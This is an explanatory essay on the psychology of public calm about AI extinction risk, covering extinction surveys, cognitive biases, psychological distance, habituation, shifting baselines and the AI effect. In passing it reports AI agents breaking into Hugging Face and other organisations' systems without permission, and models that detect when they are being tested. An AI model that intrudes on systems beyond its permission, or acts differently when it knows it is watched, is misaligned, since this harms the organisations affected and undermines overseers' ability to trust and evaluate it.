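Most people seem to focus on the immediate deaths. More of them see extinction as uniquely bad when the deaths move them less, as with zebras, or when a reminder draws their attention to the future. Of 28 people whose main cause was reducing extinction risks, 24 saw extinction as uniquely bad even without the reminder.

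The majority may not be wrong, since philosophers disagree about whether it is bad if future people never exist. People also take extinction seriously. In another survey by the same team, 78 per cent of Americans said it would be bad, and on average they rated work to prevent it as somewhat more important than other areas of government.

People give preventing extinction a lower priority when they rank it against other issues than when they are asked about it alone. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), Americans ranked eight issues. Preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. Yet in a separate survey that asked only about extinction, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk should be society's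 very highest priority. Polls on AI show the same drop when people have to choose between issues.

People ranked extinction low even though they thought it could happen. The median American put the chance at 5 per cent this century, but thought it would have to reach 30 per cent to deserve the top priority. In China the figures were 15 and 40 per cent. The low ranking is easier to defend than the 30 per cent threshold, which seems absurdly high. A 5 per cent chance of 8 billion deaths comes to 400 million expected deaths over the century, or 4 million a year. Roughly 60 million people die every year from all causes, so someone who counts only people alive today could sensibly put health care first. Counting future generations as well would probably reverse the order.

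Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. They asked half of 1,000 participants to first consider a danger that would kill everyone in a city of one million, to make the scale of extinction more obvious. This cut the median threshold from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but participants gave extinction no more priority over other issues. In another experiment, people spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply probabilities by consequences. Most mastered the method, but it didn't change their priorities either.

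These results are evidence against the idea that people neglect extinction simply because they can't handle large numbers. The researchers suspect people's priorities are fairly fixed. But on a scale from −3 (other issues first) to +3 (extinction first), the untreated group averaged 0.54 in one experiment and −0.68 in the other. The two questionnaires differed slightly, so the order or wording of the questions may have mattered more than the lessons did.

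### Yudkowsky's catalogue of biases

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks*, describes how the main known errors of judgement, including scope insensitivity, overconfidence and the affect heuristic, would affect someone's thinking about a global catastrophe.

A central bias in how people judge such harms is the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. People who live on flood plains often decline insurance even when the government subsidises it, and seem to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst possible. Human extinction may seem unlikely for the same reason, since nobody can remember an example. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, records the argument that the lack of a past AI catastrophe makes people complacent. It also records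 the reply that a century of films and novels about robot takeovers has made the idea come to mind too easily.

Other biases in the chapter would exaggerate the danger. In 1982 one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* relations would break off. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events together can never be more likely than one of them alone:

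P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Adding detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. This is a reason to be wary of detailed accounts of how AI might kill everyone, including *AI 2027*.

Yudkowsky also noticed that people who would never hurt a child may calmly say that humanity perhaps doesn't deserve to survive. He thought the size of the subject makes them think differently, so that deaths stop seeming bad. This is an observation, not an experimental result, and most of the experiments he relied on concerned much smaller matters, such as insurance or bets. He ended by warning that readers could use his list to dismiss any argument they disliked, since almost every argument resembles some known error.

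### Rare events and the lessons of experience

People learn about risks in two ways. A patient who reads that a drug causes a rash in 5 per cent of users has learned from a *description*. A doctor who has prescribed it to ten patients has learned from *experience*. Suppose each patient has an independent 5 per cent chance of a rash. The chance that none of the ten develops one is

(1 − 0.05)¹⁰ = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

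So about 60 per cent of such doctors will never have seen the side effect, and may conclude that it doesn't exist. The others will have seen it in at least one patient in ten, which is at least twice the true rate, and may fear it too much. A doctor would need 14 patients to have a better than even chance of seeing it at least once.

*Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), by Ralph Hertwig and colleagues, demonstrated the difference between reading about a rare loss and learning about it from experience. In one problem, people could either lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The gamble loses slightly more on average (0.1 × 32 = 3.2 points). Of the participants who read these numbers, 64 per cent chose the certain loss. Others saw only two unmarked buttons, which they could press as often as they liked to see the results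 before making one choice that counted. Only 28 per cent of them chose the certain loss. People typically pressed the buttons about 15 times in total per problem, so many rarely or never saw the big loss.

Elke Weber applied this to climate change in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006). Most people in rich countries had learned about global warming from scientists' descriptions, while their own experience was of ordinary weather. Weber argued that when statistics and personal experience conflict, experience usually influences feelings more, so people don't become alarmed.

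The office worker learned of Hubinger's 10 per cent from a description, and people who learn about rare events that way tend to give them too much weight. On that basis alone, the button experiment would predict too much concern about AI rather than too little. But she has also had hundreds of harmless conversations with a chatbot, and if Weber is right, these affect her feelings more than the number does. They are weak evidence about the risk, however, because Hubinger was warning about future systems.

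Experience would eventually correct the doctor's mistake, but it can't correct hers in time. Most people know about even the smaller accidents, such as the agents' break-in at Hugging Face, only from the news.

### Psychological distance

*Psychological distance* is how remote an event seems in time, space, likelihood or social closeness. *Construal level theory*, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, holds that people think about distant things more abstractly. A family may think of rest and sunshine when planning next summer's holiday, but of passports the night before they leave. The theory suggests that people think of a remote AI catastrophe as an abstract idea, which is unlikely to frighten them.

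*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory's basic claim on 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions. Participants chose between a concrete and an abstract description of everyday acts. For locking a door, the choices were "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". Some participants imagined the acts as near and others as distant. The table gives the effect size, which is the difference between the two groups divided by the typical spread of the answers. A positive number supports the theory, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

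| Kind of distance | Original study | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|
| Time (tomorrow or next year) | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space (a near or a distant city) | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Social (someone close or not) | – | −0.27 |
| Likelihood (probable or not) | – | 0.03 |

The effect of time was less than a tenth of its original size, or about a third of one extra abstract answer out of 19. The effects of space and likelihood were indistinguishable from zero. The social result contradicted the theory, but it disappeared once the researchers accounted for the abstract descriptions often sounding more flattering.

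Defenders of the theory replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* that many participants had not paid attention, some translations were poor, and the instructions were weak or confusing. They also reported a new study in which time did have an effect. Inattention is probably not the main problem, because Calderon and colleagues got nearly the same results when they left out the 17 per cent who had misunderstood the instructions. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) describes a separate project that repeated 20 randomly selected studies on larger samples, and 19 failed to replicate.

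Publication bias can explain why hundreds of published experiments supported the theory. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which makes the average published result too large. A 2015 review found a medium-sized effect, but a 2024 reanalysis that corrected for this bias put it near zero. *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that the correction method can shrink real effects too. But the new experiments, which don't depend on that correction, also found very little.

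These tests concern how abstractly people think. People might still worry less about distant dangers for another reason, such as expecting to have time to prepare. But research on climate change gives little support to that idea either. In *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) reviewed the research and found that most people already see climate change as happening now and nearby. Making it seem closer did not reliably lead people to do more about it.

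### Whether AI still seems far away

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether nearer dates change opinions about AI, in an experiment summarised in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). They divided 2,440 American adults into groups and told three of them that experts expected AI to be capable of replacing workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group read no date. Only the 2060 group worried significantly more than the control group about losing their jobs, although the 2026 group should have worried most if distance keeps people calm. The dates hardly affected support for policies such as retraining.

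The researchers suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable. An earlier date may make a warning less credible, because a date that is too close can sound like hype. By late 2026 people might believe an early date more readily. They might also respond differently to a threat to their lives than to a threat to their jobs.

Trippenbach and colleagues report that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about harms close to people's lives, such as unemployment. This fits the experiment if what matters is how easily people can see themselves in the story, whatever its date. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes two experiments in which participants worked with an AI to write a personal scenario about a distant policy risk. The risk then felt closer to them than to people who had read an expert's scenario, by a little over a third of the typical spread in the answers. Some participants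 still didn't believe the scenarios. One said that a 14-month wait for cancer care was unrealistic, and others doubted that cuts to science funding would cause long waits. A risk can apparently feel closer without becoming convincing, and people who feel close to a risk may not worry about it.

Most kinds of distance are now short for the office worker. Hubinger was talking about the next decade, the worker uses an early form of the technology at her desk every day, and the victims would include her own family. Only distance in likelihood remains, because no comparable disaster has ever happened. But she already accepts that the danger is real, so saying it seems hypothetical to her mostly restates the puzzle.

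Other people may still think advanced AI is further off than experts do. In a survey that began in April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would succeed at least 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and 2037 among the public. Distance in time may therefore help explain why some people are calm, but it can't explain much about those who believe the short forecasts.

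## Habituation to repeated advances

By the autumn of 2026, people who followed AI were hearing about a major advance almost every week. If the news frightened them at first, the fright may have worn off. This could happen even to someone like the office worker, who believes the danger is real, because habituation does not depend on belief. But "getting used to" AI can mean that it no longer surprises her or that it no longer worries her, and only the loss of worry would leave her concern too low.

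### What counts as habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus because the stimulus keeps recurring. A dog that barks at the first ten trams outside a new flat and ignores the eleventh has probably habituated to trams. In 2009 the neuroscientist Catharine Rankin and colleagues revised the standard list of nine features of habituation and added a tenth. Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues (2019), in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*, quote the list and use computer simulations to show that one model can reproduce every feature on it.

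The definition of habituation excludes cases where the dog stops barking because it is hoarse or because the noise has dulled its hearing. One way to check for these is to present a different stimulus. Habituation spreads only partly to other stimuli, so a habituated dog should still bark at a fire engine, while a hoarse one can't. A different stimulus can also bring back the response to the old one, which researchers call *dishabituation*. For example, crabs that had stopped withdrawing from the sight of a predator withdrew from it again after a loud 50-second noise, though a quieter 10-second noise had no clear effect.

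If the stimulus stops for a while, the response returns at least in part. Rest also relieves fatigue, so recovery doesn't rule out fatigue, but it does help to distinguish habituation from a change of mind. If the office worker has decided that the danger from AI is small, a few quiet months should not make her afraid again. The table shows how she would react in each case.

| | Habituated to AI warnings | Exhausted | Decided the danger is small |
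|---|---|---|---|
| Another warning after three quiet months | Some fear returns | Some fear returns, if she has rested | Little fear |
| A new kind of AI incident this week | Fear | Little fear | Little fear, unless it changes her mind |
| Bad news about something else this week | Fear | Little fear | Fear |

Strong stimuli can instead cause *sensitisation*, in which the response grows. After a burglary, someone may jump at every noise for weeks. According to Rankin's list, weak stimuli lose their effect fastest, and very intense ones may never lose it. A response may also rise before it falls, because habituation and sensitisation can operate at once. Routine product launches should therefore soon provoke little reaction, while an incident like the agents' break-in at Hugging Face could make people more nervous about the next one. But a theory that allows reactions to rise or fall can be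 made to fit almost any outcome afterwards. Testing it would require predicting which events are strong enough to sensitise people.

The list is also based largely on simple reflexes, such as a rat's startle at a noise, and on stimuli that stay the same. AI systems have become more capable from one generation to the next, so the public is reacting to a stimulus that keeps growing. Habituation is therefore at best a loose analogy for how people respond to news about AI.

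### Surprise and concern

Surprise depends on how unlikely a person thought an event was. Information theorists measure it in bits:

surprise = log₂(1 ÷ the probability she gave the event)

An event that someone thought 90 per cent likely carries 0.15 bits of surprise for them, one they thought 1 per cent likely carries 6.6 bits, and one they were certain of carries none. Concern should depend on the danger that remains, rather than on surprise, and predicting an event correctly does not reduce that danger.

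Suppose a programmer thought in 2023 that AI would very probably be proving famous theorems by 2026, and that more advanced systems would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. When AI does prove the theorems by then, she shrugs. Her reaction is reasonable because she has learned hardly anything, so her estimate should stay at about 10 per cent. Her brother expected none of this and is astounded. He has good reason to raise his own estimate, perhaps from 1 per cent to 3. Anyone who watched them read the news would think he was more worried, although her estimate is still more than three times his.

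A muted reaction to a new advance is therefore poor evidence of complacency. The programmer would be mistaken only if she took her lack of surprise as a sign of safety. People who have followed a hurricane forecast for three days aren't surprised when the wind rises, but they still need to board up their windows.

Habituation may depend partly on expectation. Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues use a model, devised by the psychologist Allan Wagner, in which a stimulus has less effect if it is already in memory. The model treats a stimulus as a large set of elements. In one example, the stimulus activates 80 per cent of the elements that are at rest. These soon pass into a second state, in which the stimulus cannot reactivate them, and return to rest only slowly. If the stimulus reappears 32 time steps later, about half of the elements are still in the second state, so it activates only about 40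 per cent of the total.

That effect is temporary, but an animal that repeatedly meets a stimulus in the same place comes to expect it there, and may then respond less to it for days or weeks. Readers of a news app that reports an AI breakthrough every morning might similarly react less because they expect the news, whether or not they still think AI is dangerous.

### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

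Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, recorded his reactions to a run of AI advances on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 372 mathematical results, and the next day Aaronson (2026) called it "surely one of the biggest days in mathematical history". One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. A month later, Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that AI was solving open problems too quickly for him to write about every major result. He made an exception for that conjecture because it bears his name.

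A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859, appeared on 20 November. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, which experts had long regarded as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, the most famous open question in computer science. The same day, three researchers posted a faster way to find the network with the lowest total weight that connects a set of points. An AI supplied the main ideas. Moshkovitz had spent about two years on that problem. Aaronson (2026), who says he doesn't much like alcohol, titled his piece *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

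The next day Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that the Riemann proof, which had appeared the previous Friday, "already feels like last week's news". He also mentioned a theorem about quantum computing that Yupan Liu had proved with AI's help and posted a few days earlier. In 2025 it would have been one of the best results of the year in its field, but now, he wrote, "I had to remind myself it had even happened".

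The rest of the post, as its title suggests, is far from jaded, even though that remark looks like habituation on its own. Aaronson describes a dinner where he and his guests had their phones out, waiting for the next proof to appear. He was most shocked that evening by a result about multiplying two *n* × *n* grids of numbers. OpenAI had shown in October that this takes roughly *n*^(9/4) steps at most, and it had now proved that no method can do substantially better. He had never expected such a proof to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

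So Aaronson barely reacted to another theorem of a familiar kind, but a new kind of theorem astonished him. This fits the limited spread of habituation that Rankin's list describes, but there is a simpler explanation. After dozens of similar results, he learned almost nothing new about what AI could do from Liu's theorem, whereas he learned a great deal from the proof about multiplication. Liu's theorem may also have looked small beside the Riemann hypothesis, or Aaronson may have had too much else to read. His posts can't show which explanation is right.

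He remained concerned even as his surprise faded. He wrote of a "terrifying rollercoaster" and hoped that his children would be glad to live in the world at the bottom of it. He is also virtually certain that AI companies have unpublished results that bear on breaking encryption, though he is much less sure what they are. A result that could expose people's bank accounts would be just as dangerous if the public had grown bored with AI's achievements in mathematics.

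In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson writes that his nine-year-old son was not surprised by the proof. The boy may be too young to find such proofs strange, as his father suspects. A reader who commented under the post was not surprised either, but he had predicted the proof repeatedly and had a bet with another reader about the date. Their reactions looked the same, so researchers who want to interpret people's calm need to know what those people expected beforehand.

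A couple of days before the Riemann proof, Moshkovitz had pointed out a water leak in their house. Aaronson began to object that many of the smartest people he knew expected the known world to end in 12 to 18 months. "We should still fix the leak," she replied. Fixing the leak makes sense however concerned someone is about AI, and so does the office worker's use of a chatbot for her email.

Aaronson is a specialist. Most people have never heard of VP ≠ VNP, and they can't have habituated to advances they never reacted to. The general public could more plausibly have habituated to warnings and accidents, but stated concern in Pew's yearly surveys has held steady since 2023. People could still feel less worried while giving the same answers. Researchers who tracked felt worry from one model release to the next would also need to record reactions to other news, since a general decline would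 suggest exhaustion rather than habituation to AI news.

### Why minds adapt

Getting used to things has advantages, which Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, explored with simulated agents. These were simple programs that learned by trial and error to find food on a grid. Standing on the food square earned one point per step. The researchers could make an agent learn from those points alone, or also from how the points compared with two standards:

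felt reward = *w*₁ × points + *w*₂ × (points − expectation) + *w*₃ × (points − aspiration)

The expectation is what the agent has learned to expect from that move, so it shifts with experience. The aspiration is a level the researchers set in advance, and the weights determine how much each part counts. In one experiment, each agent had 5,000 steps, and the food moved to a different corner every 1,250 steps. The table gives the average score of the best agent of each type.

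| What the agent learned from | Points |
|---|---|
| Points alone | 840 |
| Points compared with expectation | 1,483 |
| Points compared with aspiration | 2,669 |
| Both comparisons | 2,846 |

A smaller simulation shows why the comparisons helped. The agents valued a future point 1 per cent less for each step they had to wait for it. An agent that counted the food's full reward of 1 point per step therefore learned to value staying beside it at 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 points. When the food disappeared, the agent took so long to unlearn this value that it kept waiting at the empty square. An agent with an aspiration of 0.95 counted only 0.05 points per step as reward, so it valued the square at 0.05 ÷ 0.01 = 5 points and soon went looking elsewhere.

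The drawback of adapting is that the agents that collected the most food were never fully content, if felt reward is a crude measure of happiness, as Dubey and colleagues assume. People may get used to a pay rise for a similar reason, since someone who stayed satisfied with their first rise forever would have less reason to look for a better job.

The argument applies less clearly to threats. Suppose an agent has come to expect −0.5 from a poisoned square that takes away one point. Relative to that expectation, the harm is only −1 − (−0.5) = −0.5, although the poison is as harmful as ever. Getting used to food is useful because it makes an agent look for more, but getting used to poison gives it less reason to move away. In *The normalization of (almost) everything*, Dubey extends the argument to threats, claiming that minds can get used to climate change and even to existential risks. The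 simulations make this plausible, but they modelled agents looking for food.

They also suggest that adapted minds respond strongly to change. When the food vanished, the agent that used both comparisons reacted most strongly to the loss and found the new location fastest. If people have adapted to rapid AI progress in the same way, a year without progress might startle them more than another breakthrough would.

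### Threats that grow slowly

Sharot and Sunstein (2024), a neuroscientist and a law professor, apply habituation to politics in a newspaper essay, *Why People Fail to Notice Horrors Around Them*. They argue that a threat that starts small and grows gradually arouses less emotion and resistance than one that arrives at full size. They quote a German who lived under the Nazis and recalled that each act was worse than the last, "but only a little worse". The essay does not mention AI, but by the same reasoning, a public that would have been horrified in 2019 by AI agents breaking into websites might accept them in 2026, having met each intermediate step separately.

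Their first example, the smell of coffee in a café, is one of the weaker ones. People stop noticing the smell within 20 minutes because, they write, neurons in the nose stop firing. As they describe it, that is a dulling of the senses, which the standard definition of habituation excludes.

Sharot and Sunstein also reinterpret Stanley Milgram's obedience study from the early 1960s. Milgram told volunteers to give another person electric shocks, which were in fact fake, and to raise the voltage one step at a time. Sharot and Sunstein suggest that the small steps dulled the volunteers' guilt, and doubt that so many would have complied if the first shock had been strong. They may be right that the steps mattered, but Milgram reported that many volunteers sweated, trembled and stuttered as the shocks grew stronger, so they still seem to have felt distress. The small steps may have worked because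 no single one gave people an obvious place to stop.

An experiment in Sharot's laboratory provides more direct evidence. Fifty-five people advised a partner on how much money was in glass jars of pennies. In some rounds they could profit at the partner's expense by exaggerating, and their lies grew larger over the session. Twenty-five of them did the task in a brain scanner. Areas linked with emotion, mainly the amygdala, responded less to a lie of a given size later in the session than earlier. The more the response to one lie had dropped, the larger the next lie tended to be.

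The office worker's situation is very different, because she is living with a danger that other people created, while the volunteers were getting used to their own wrongdoing over a single session. Brain activity is also an indirect measure of emotion. Repetition alone was not enough either, since lies that benefited only the partner did not clearly grow in a follow-up. The closest parallel in AI might be an employee who skips a minor safety check to meet a deadline, feels bad about it, and finds it easier to skip a more important one before the next release.

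AI may also have advanced too abruptly for the argument to apply. Progress inside the companies may be fairly smooth, but the public learns of it in jumps. ChatGPT appeared suddenly in November 2022, and OpenAI's 372 mathematical results came out on one day. Where change is slow, it may also alter what people regard as normal, which is a separate process from an emotion fading.

Sharot and Sunstein hope that the remedy will come from "dishabituation entrepreneurs", people who have not got used to an evil and make others see it afresh. Their examples include Rosa Parks and Malala Yousafzai. Jacob Coxon could be an example for AI, since a researcher giving up his job is a different kind of stimulus from another expert giving a probability. But his success may be hard to repeat, because, according to Rankin's list, a stimulus that restores an old response becomes less effective each time it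 recurs. A tenth resignation would probably cause less alarm than the first.

### Hearing the arguments again

If repetition dulls people's reactions, those who have heard the most about AI risk should respond least to hearing about it again. The Harvard survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found something like this. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued for 13 minutes that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. The moderator then put objections to him in a 35-minute conversation, after which the audience asked questions. The table shows how respondents changed their estimates of the risk, excluding one who had known nothing about the subject.

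| Heard or read beforehand | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The survey asked about probabilities, so the experts' answers don't show whether they have become jaded. An argument that someone already knows gives her no new reason to change her estimate. A person who weighed Soares's case carefully in 2024 had already updated her estimate then, and she could leave the hall with it unchanged and still feel as frightened as anyone else there.

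If the well-informed had already raised their estimates, as this explanation assumes, they should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers, but they did not. They may also have met the counterarguments, so that their earlier changes cancelled out, or the newcomers who came may have been unusually worried for people who knew so little. The survey also asked about prior knowledge only at the end, when people surprised by the talk might have understated how much they had known before. The fall among the experts comes from just two people.

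Only 89 of the roughly 180 attendees could be matched across both questionnaires. The audience was also far from typical. Before Soares spoke, the matched respondents' median estimate was around 50 per cent, while the median AI researcher gave 5 per cent in answer to a similar question in 2023. People tired of hearing about the end of the world probably did not attend, so the survey would have missed those most likely to have habituated.

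## Normalisation and moving standards

*Normalisation* is a shift in what people judge normal or acceptable. It and habituation can each occur without the other. A rail passenger who began commuting when the trains ran on time may, after several bad years, call a ten-minute delay a good day. Her standard has dropped, but she hasn't habituated, because delays still annoy her. A surgeon may habituate to gunshot wounds within a year, no longer feeling sick at the sight of them, and still think that no city should put up with so many shootings.

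The same difference could matter for AI. Suppose that by December the office worker no longer feels anything when she reads that AI agents have broken into a website, but still thinks no company should let this happen. She has habituated, but she could still act on her opinion by writing to her representative. If she instead thinks a break-in every month or two is to be expected, her standard has moved and she would see no reason to write.

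Researchers could separate the two by describing the same incident to similar groups of people a year apart and asking each group how upsetting and how acceptable it was. Polls on AI mostly cover the technology in general, and what "AI" refers to changes as the technology does, so they can't show whether standards have moved.

### Shifting baselines

In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described how his own profession had lost track of the fish. Each generation of scientists took the stocks it found at the start of its career as the baseline and measured losses from there. The next generation started with emptier seas and took those as normal. Pauly called this *shifting baselines*. If three generations each watch a stock shrink by 30 per cent, the share left is

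0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34

Two-thirds of the fish have gone, although no scientist has seen a loss of more than 30 per cent.

Generations turn over too slowly for this to explain much about AI, since ChatGPT is only four years old, but staff turn over faster. A researcher who joined an AI company in 2026 has probably only worked with models that can detect when they are being tested, and may regard this as part of the job. Coxon, who called it a daily fact, still found it alarming after three years in the industry. It would be interesting to know whether newer colleagues do.

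Individuals can also forget what used to seem normal to them. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how quickly this happens with the weather. They collected 2.18 billion tweets that 12.8 million people in the continental United States posted between March 2014 and November 2016, and used a word list to find those about weather. For each county and week of the year, they compared the temperature with the local average for 1981–1990. They estimated how the number of weather tweets depended on the current temperature and on the temperatures of the previous 15 years, allowing for rain, cloud, humidity and the number of Twitter users.

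People tweeted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season. But in the colder part of the sample, a week 3 °C below the old average no longer attracted extra tweets once a county had experienced such weeks for more than five years running. Interest in unusual heat seemed to fade even faster, though the estimates were less precise. The pattern suggested that people were comparing each week with the weather of two to eight years earlier, so that

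baseline = *w*₂ × (temperature 2 years ago) + … + *w*₈ × (temperature 8 years ago)

where the weights add up to 1 and the years from two to four count most. As a simplified example, suppose a town warms by 0.05 °C a year and all seven years count equally. The baseline is then always five years out of date, and each year seems 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 °C too warm. After 80 years the town is 4 °C hotter and the weather still seems only 0.25 °C too warm.

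People might have stopped remarking on the weather because they had adapted to it, for instance by buying air conditioners. To check, the researchers scored the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather, using software that counts positive and negative words. Extreme temperatures still lowered people's mood after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped commenting on them. Like the rail passenger, they had come to see the conditions as normal without becoming habituated to them. However, word counts are a crude measure of mood, and people who tweet are not typical of the population.

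Moore and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect, after the story that a frog will stay in slowly heated water until it dies. The story, which they call apocryphal, is false. In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that healthy frogs tried to escape as the water warmed, and that only frogs whose brains he had removed stayed in it.

The study is less reassuring about AI than the frog's behaviour might suggest, but its findings are hard to apply to AI. How unusual things seem depends on how fast they change as well as on how old the baseline is. Temperatures rise so slowly that a five-year-old baseline hides nearly all of the warming, but it would hide very little of the change in AI. Anyone who judged the models of 2026 by those of 2021 would be amazed every day. If people do find today's AI normal, their baseline must be moving within months, much faster than anything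 in the tweet study. The researchers also expect people to normalise storms, floods and fires more slowly than average temperatures, and an AI agent breaking into a company is more like one of those events than a change in average temperature.

### Graphs that make slow change visible

Rachit Dubey, who used simulated agents to study adaptation, also helped lead a project on how to make gradual change more noticeable. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Nature Human Behaviour, July 2025), Liu, Snell and colleagues showed people one of two kinds of graph. One plotted a town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the other showed only whether the local lake froze each winter. The researchers matched each temperature graph with a lake graph whose trend was equally strong, with correlations between time and the data of 0.1 to 0.7.

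The main experiment recruited 799 Americans and used a fictional town. A later experiment with 247 people used the records of five real lakes. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 10, how much climate change had affected the place and how much its temperature had changed.

| | Temperature graph | Freezing record | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional town: effect of climate change | 6.6 | 7.5 | 0.40 |
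| Fictional town: change in temperature | 6.6 | 7.3 | 0.32 |
| Real lakes: effect of climate change | 6.7 | 7.8 | 0.49 |
| Real lakes: change in temperature | 6.6 | 8.0 | 0.70 |

People who saw no temperatures thought the temperature had changed more than people who saw a graph of it did. Adding a trend line to the graph did not remove the difference in the perceived effect of climate change, so people who saw the graph had probably not just missed the trend.

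A further experiment with 398 people suggests an explanation. All the data had a steady rate of change, but 73 per cent of those shown a yes-or-no record of freezing thought it contained a sudden shift, against 56 per cent of those shown temperatures. In both groups, people who perceived a shift rated the effect of climate change higher. When temperatures vary by several degrees from one winter to the next, a slow rise looks like part of the usual variation, whereas a run of frozen winters followed by a run of unfrozen ones looks like a break. A statistical model showed the same tendency, but the researchers had built it to look for a single sudden break, so it could not have identified the change as gradual.

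In the experiments, people rated a change as larger when they saw a yes-or-no record, but their ratings were not necessarily more accurate. Part of the effect comes from people seeing a break that isn't there, and Liu and colleagues recommend showing both kinds of graph where possible. They also note that participants answered after a single look, so the effect might fade if people saw such graphs every week.

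Most measures of AI progress resemble the temperature graph because they show small gains, such as a few more points on a test or a few more hours of working alone than the last model managed. The equivalent of the lake might be a calendar with one square per month, coloured in if AI agents got into another organisation's computers without permission. Readers could see the coloured squares become more common. Nobody seems to have tested such a calendar on the public. It would be less reliable than the lake record, because anyone can see whether a lake has frozen, while a blank month might only mean that nobody had noticed a break-in or that the company had kept quiet.

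A one-off milestone, such as the first AI proof of a famous theorem, is also either reached or not, which makes it easier to record. But somebody has to choose the milestone, and they may choose badly. The proposed limit of 10²⁶ training calculations was a clear line, but developers crossed it without disaster. People may also decide that a milestone never meant very much once a machine has reached it.

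### The AI effect

The *AI effect* is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Chess is the usual example. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, many people said it was only calculating. The computer scientist Larry Tesler had joked in about 1970 that "intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Pamela McCorduck described the pattern in her history of AI, *Machines Who Think* (1979).

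The effect could reduce concern about AI. If people decide that each new ability isn't real intelligence, then real intelligence always seems as far off as before, and so does the danger they associate with it. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed this kind of talk when the program AlphaGo was beating the best players of the board game Go. Santoro recalled that people kept turning to what AI couldn't yet do, "as if we wanted to reassure ourselves that nothing had ...".

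But people sometimes have good reason to change their minds about what an ability shows. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue played by examining some 200 million positions a second and could not hold a conversation. Hofstadter concluded from this that one could play superb chess without deep thought, just as one can fly without flapping one's wings.

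The strength of a test as evidence is a ratio:

strength = P(machine passes, if it has general intelligence) ÷ P(machine passes, if it doesn't)

Suppose someone in 1979 thought that a machine with general intelligence would have a 90 per cent chance of winning at chess, and a machine without it a 1 per cent chance. A win would then multiply the odds that the machine had general intelligence by 90. Once it is clear that a fast computer can win without general intelligence, the second probability also rises to around 90 per cent. The ratio between the two falls to about 1, so a win is no longer evidence of anything more than skill at chess.

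It is reasonable to say that chess needed less general intelligence than people thought, because Deep Blue could do nothing else. That argument is harder to make about the systems of 2026, because a single model can write an office worker's emails, prove theorems and find security holes. A sceptic could still argue that each of these tasks needs less general intelligence than people thought, but would have to explain why the abilities so often appear together. The argument is also more convincing if the sceptic says beforehand which ability would count as evidence of general intelligence. Monin told Simmons that people responded to each advance by calling it just mimicry and pattern matching, although humans learn by imitation too.

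Whether an ability counts as intelligence makes little difference to the danger. An agent that breaks into a hospital's computers does the same damage whether it reasons or merely matches patterns. Someone who worries less because AI "isn't really intelligent" is relying on a definition of intelligence, unless she means that there is something dangerous AI can't do.

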